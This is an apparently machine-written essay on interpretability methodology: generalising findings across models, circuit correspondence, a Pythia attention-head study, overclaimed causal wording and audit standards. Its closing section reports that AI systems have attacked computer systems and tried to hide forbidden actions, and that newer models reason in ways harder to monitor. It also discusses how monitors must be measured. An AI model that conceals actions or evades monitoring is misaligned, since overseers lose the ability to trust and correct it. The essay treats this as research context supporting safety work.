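A deliberately uneven sample can still provide an estimate of prevalence if the researcher knows how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose 95% of the prompts in a population are ordinary and 5% are unusual, and the researcher tests 50 of each, drawn at random. If the mechanism operates on 45 of the ordinary prompts and 10 of the unusual ones, it operates on 55% of the sample. Weighting each kind by its frequency in the population gives an estimated prevalence of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 87%.

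## From one model to claims about language models

An estimate such as 87% describes only the model tested, however carefully researchers sample prompts. A claim about language models in general also needs a sample of models. Earlier results are mixed. Four models used an intermediate state to find a capital, but three others each solved IOI by a different mechanism.

### Describing particulars and seeking laws

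The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished nomothetic from idiographic research in 1894, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the distinction to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. They say every science begins with observations and can then look for general laws (nomothetic), go on describing and classifying (idiographic), or do both. They give physics as a typical nomothetic science and note that people often consider biology idiographic.

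Some researchers worry that interpretability could get stuck at description. Cataloguing every feature in a model may be like naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They rate circuit research poorly at finding general laws, because the field has few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

A general law here means a statement about all cases that is true, and not merely by accident. For example, it is a law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but it would be a coincidence if every member of a school board were bald. A regularity across language models could be either. If ten models share a mechanism and all ten learned from much the same web pages, the mechanism may reflect those pages rather than language models in general. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the training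 data or explain why any model that predicts text should develop the mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that fields that look for laws have tended to progress faster. This is hard to test, because researchers may look for laws mainly in subjects regular enough to have them.

### Which models a finding could apply to

Trott argues that interpretability researchers can't easily say what population their models come from, or what a representative sample would be. Developers built most existing models for particular research or commercial purposes, so these models aren't a random sample of possible models. Trott suggests starting from the properties known to affect how a model works: its architecture (including size and depth), its training data, and the random parameter values it has before training.

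Similar models provide less independent evidence than dissimilar ones, just as prompts from one template provide less than prompts from several. Two of the four models in the Dallas studies are versions of Google's Gemma, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models would be, although nobody has measured how much weaker.

### What makes two circuits the same

Before counting the models that have a circuit, researchers need a way to recognise it. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in different models might correspond:

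| Axis | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are |
| Positional | The components' place, such as layer 3 or halfway through the model |
| Developmental | The point in training when the components appear, such as after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | The components' links to others, such as following directly after heads of a certain kind |
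| Configurational | The region that the components occupy in the space of possible weights |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for saying that two circuits match, and treats the other axes as ways to become more confident. Induction heads do well by this standard. When a token recurs, an induction head predicts whatever followed it the first time, so if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier, a second "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. Researchers have found these heads in models of various sizes, where they form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths and work with another head that attends to the previous token. Trott suspects that mechanisms like this generalise well because they deal with tokens, the units a model works with, and clearly help it predict the next one.

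It can be hard to establish even that two components share a function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare interpretability methods to ways of examining two iron filings that look and weigh the same. Only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two attention heads could attend to the same tokens but have different effects when a researcher ablates them.

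Whether a finding from one model holds for others also depends on the level of description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists likewise study organs, cells and molecules, and the level that matters most depends on the researcher's goal. Two models could therefore share a mechanism at one level and differ at the level below. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although the components carrying it out changed.

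But a higher-level description can be too easy for models to fit. "The model uses the earlier names to choose the next one" is true of almost any model that succeeds at IOI, so researchers learn very little from finding that it holds in ten models. The description should be detailed enough that a model could do the task without fitting it.

### Thirty-six models of one family

Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on a simple mechanism called a 1-back head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. Trott looked for these heads in 36 Pythia models, all trained on the same data. The models came in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine models of each size that started from different random parameters.

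For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1),

where A(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token *j* while processing token *i*. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. In a sentence of four tokens, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would give a score of 0.8. Trott used sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model across 16 points in training.

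Scores consistently rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), less than 1% of the way through training. One curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. Two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. Larger models' scores started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher levels.

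The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the starting parameters, and the layer varied even more across models of different sizes. When Trott used a different measure, which compared a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one, the findings about timing held up but those about position did not.

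The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the 16 points come from the first 1,000 steps, when scores were still low in every model. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will be strongly correlated. The shared starting point of the rise is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the study doesn't establish that they have the same function.

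The nine versions of each size show that the starting parameters made little difference to the timing. But all 36 models were trained on the same data, so they provide no more evidence than one model would about whether the training data mattered. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, because findings that didn't generalise between near-identical models would be unlikely to generalise further.

### When only one model matters

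A company that relies on one model may not care whether other models work the same way. Identical copies of that model can serve millions of people, so understanding it is much more useful than understanding one patient usually is. Trott accepts that generalising across models would not matter if interpretability were purely idiographic, that is, concerned only with understanding individual models.

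A purely idiographic account is enough to explain something that has already happened, such as one bad answer to a customer. But the company probably also wants to know what the model will do next, on prompts that nobody has analysed. Similarly, a neurologist deciding whether one patient can safely drive has to generalise from a few tests to situations on the road. If anyone is going to use an account of a deployed model for prediction, it has to apply to other prompts, even if it doesn't apply to other models.

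Ignoring other models also works only while the model being studied stays the same. Trott quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if little carried over between models, researchers would have to focus on a few important ones and "hope they stop changing every year".

Trott argues that automatically analysing each new model from scratch would not solve this problem, because researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of the huge number of separate results. Automation would also make the search for laws easier by supplying the large samples of models that such a theory needs.

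### Three kinds of causal claim

A claim can go beyond its evidence even if it concerns only one model. Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. The Dallas prompt can illustrate the rungs:

| Rung | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A go with B? | Are Texas features active when Haiku answers "Austin"? |
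| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does replacing them with California features change the answer? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Would changing A have changed B in this instance? | Would Haiku have failed to answer "Austin" on this run without them? |

Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on the top rung, such as the claim that a set of heads is *the* circuit for a task. Patching usually supports only second-rung claims, because it shows that changing a component changes the output, but changing other components might have the same effect.

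Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify seems too strict for some questions about language models. A researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, whereas nobody can replay a patient's day without the stroke. Rerunning the prompt comes close to answering the counterfactual question about that activation. Joshi and colleagues object that patching leaves out a model of what stays fixed and how everything else responds, though they list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as open. Their caution is more convincing for claims about concepts. Setting certain features to zero is a definite change, but "if Haiku had not thought of Texas" could describe many different changes, with different results.

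### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues used the ladder to rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They rated each claim twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. In their codebook, "correlates with" belongs on the first rung, "causally affects" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. A claim exceeds its evidence if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

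Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings, with some human oversight. Of the 185 claims it could score, 86 matched their evidence, 76 were one rung too high and 23 were two rungs too high. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims using one fixed prompt.

| Rater | Claims that exceed their evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (main ratings) | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (fixed prompt) | 41.9% |
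| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

The share therefore depends heavily on the rater, and even the same model gave answers nearly 12 percentage points apart under different procedures. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. They had set the threshold for substantial agreement beforehand at above 0.6, so the wording ratings fell short. All seven models agreed on the method's rung in 70% of cases, but on the wording's rung in only 34%.

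Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that their ratings are correct. Their training data included interpretability papers, so they could all have learned the same misreading of a phrase. Joshi and colleagues call the agreement a check on consistency, not on validity. They checked 43 of the main ratings against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction, but a full set of ratings by human experts would be a much better test.

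The main figure depends as much on the codebook as on the raters. The codebook ignores hedges, so "may encode" gets the same rung as "encodes". It also counts "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although many authors probably just mean the circuit they found. Twelve claims exceeded their evidence only because of conventional wording like this, and reclassifying them lowers the figure from 53.5% to 47%. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, two rungs lower than their codebook does. By that standard, someone who had only shown that a classifier can read Y from the model's activity could say that the model encodes Y.

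The papers were not a random sample, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for the whole field. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. In one of their examples, several groups had replicated the findings of a paper whose wording was too strong. The ratings do support the conclusion that readers can often take a stronger causal claim from a paper than its method justifies.

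The score doesn't measure the other kind of overreach, generalising too far. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in GPT-2, sees IOI performance drop and writes that ablating such heads impairs IOI in language models. The claim would pass because both the method and the wording are on the second rung, even though the evidence comes from one model.

### Proposed standards

Hu and colleagues propose questions for researchers to revisit as their evidence grows. How much does the result depend on how it was measured? Is the neuron, feature or circuit the right thing to study? Does the model use the information that a researcher can find in it? What does each component do, and how do the components depend on each other? What stays the same across random starting parameters, model sizes and other conditions?

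An experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement illustrates the question about dependence. Neurons on both sides of the brain fired in a pattern that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the wait ended. Evidently, either side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed. Gong and colleagues used similar reasoning when they ablated both the name-copying heads and their backups in GPT-2 small.

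*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for auditing studies with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

Lan and colleagues offer a ten-step audit for activation patching as an example of a possible standard. Auditors would define the behaviour, collect the code, prompts and random seeds, and check that the altered prompts are realistic and change the model's answer. They would then check the measure of success and the components patched, record results before patching, and reproduce some of the published effects. Finally, they would vary the measure, alterations, seeds and prompts, and review the causal interpretation.

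In an imaginary audit, Lan and colleagues apply steps like these to a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of symptoms. The study passes every check except the one on its measure, which is the probability of the answer "urgent". Some invented figures show how this can mislead:

| Answer | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" | 20% | 30% |
| "Not urgent" | 40% | 60% |
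| Anything else | 40% | 10% |

Patching raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" by half each, so "not urgent" remains twice as likely. The difference between the two answers' logits, which is the logarithm of this ratio, is also unchanged. The component looks important if we measure only the probability of "urgent", but patching it doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

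An audit like this can catch a bad measurement, but it does little to prevent unsupported generalisation to other models, because none of the ten steps requires testing a model of a different size or design. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues is more useful here. Its last item is to state what the claim covers and what it doesn't, for example that it covers English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small but not larger models or other languages. This takes one sentence and would make it much clearer which of several claims an author is making.

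Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop such guidelines together on a public platform that would also host failed replications and partial results. They caution that passing an audit doesn't prove a study correct, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested it in practice.

### From complete explanations to monitoring

Some of the largest interpretability teams now put less weight on explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now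 concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be easier. Another is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team increasingly investigates why.

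These two kinds of work need different evidence. An investigation of one incident mainly tries to explain that incident, so a worked example of what the model did on that occasion is the natural place to start. A monitor has to work on conversations that nobody has examined, so its developers need to know how often it catches bad behaviour and how often it raises false alarms across a defined population of prompts. They would also have to remeasure both rates for each new model, because a change like the one in Mythos 5.2 could make the old figures wrong.
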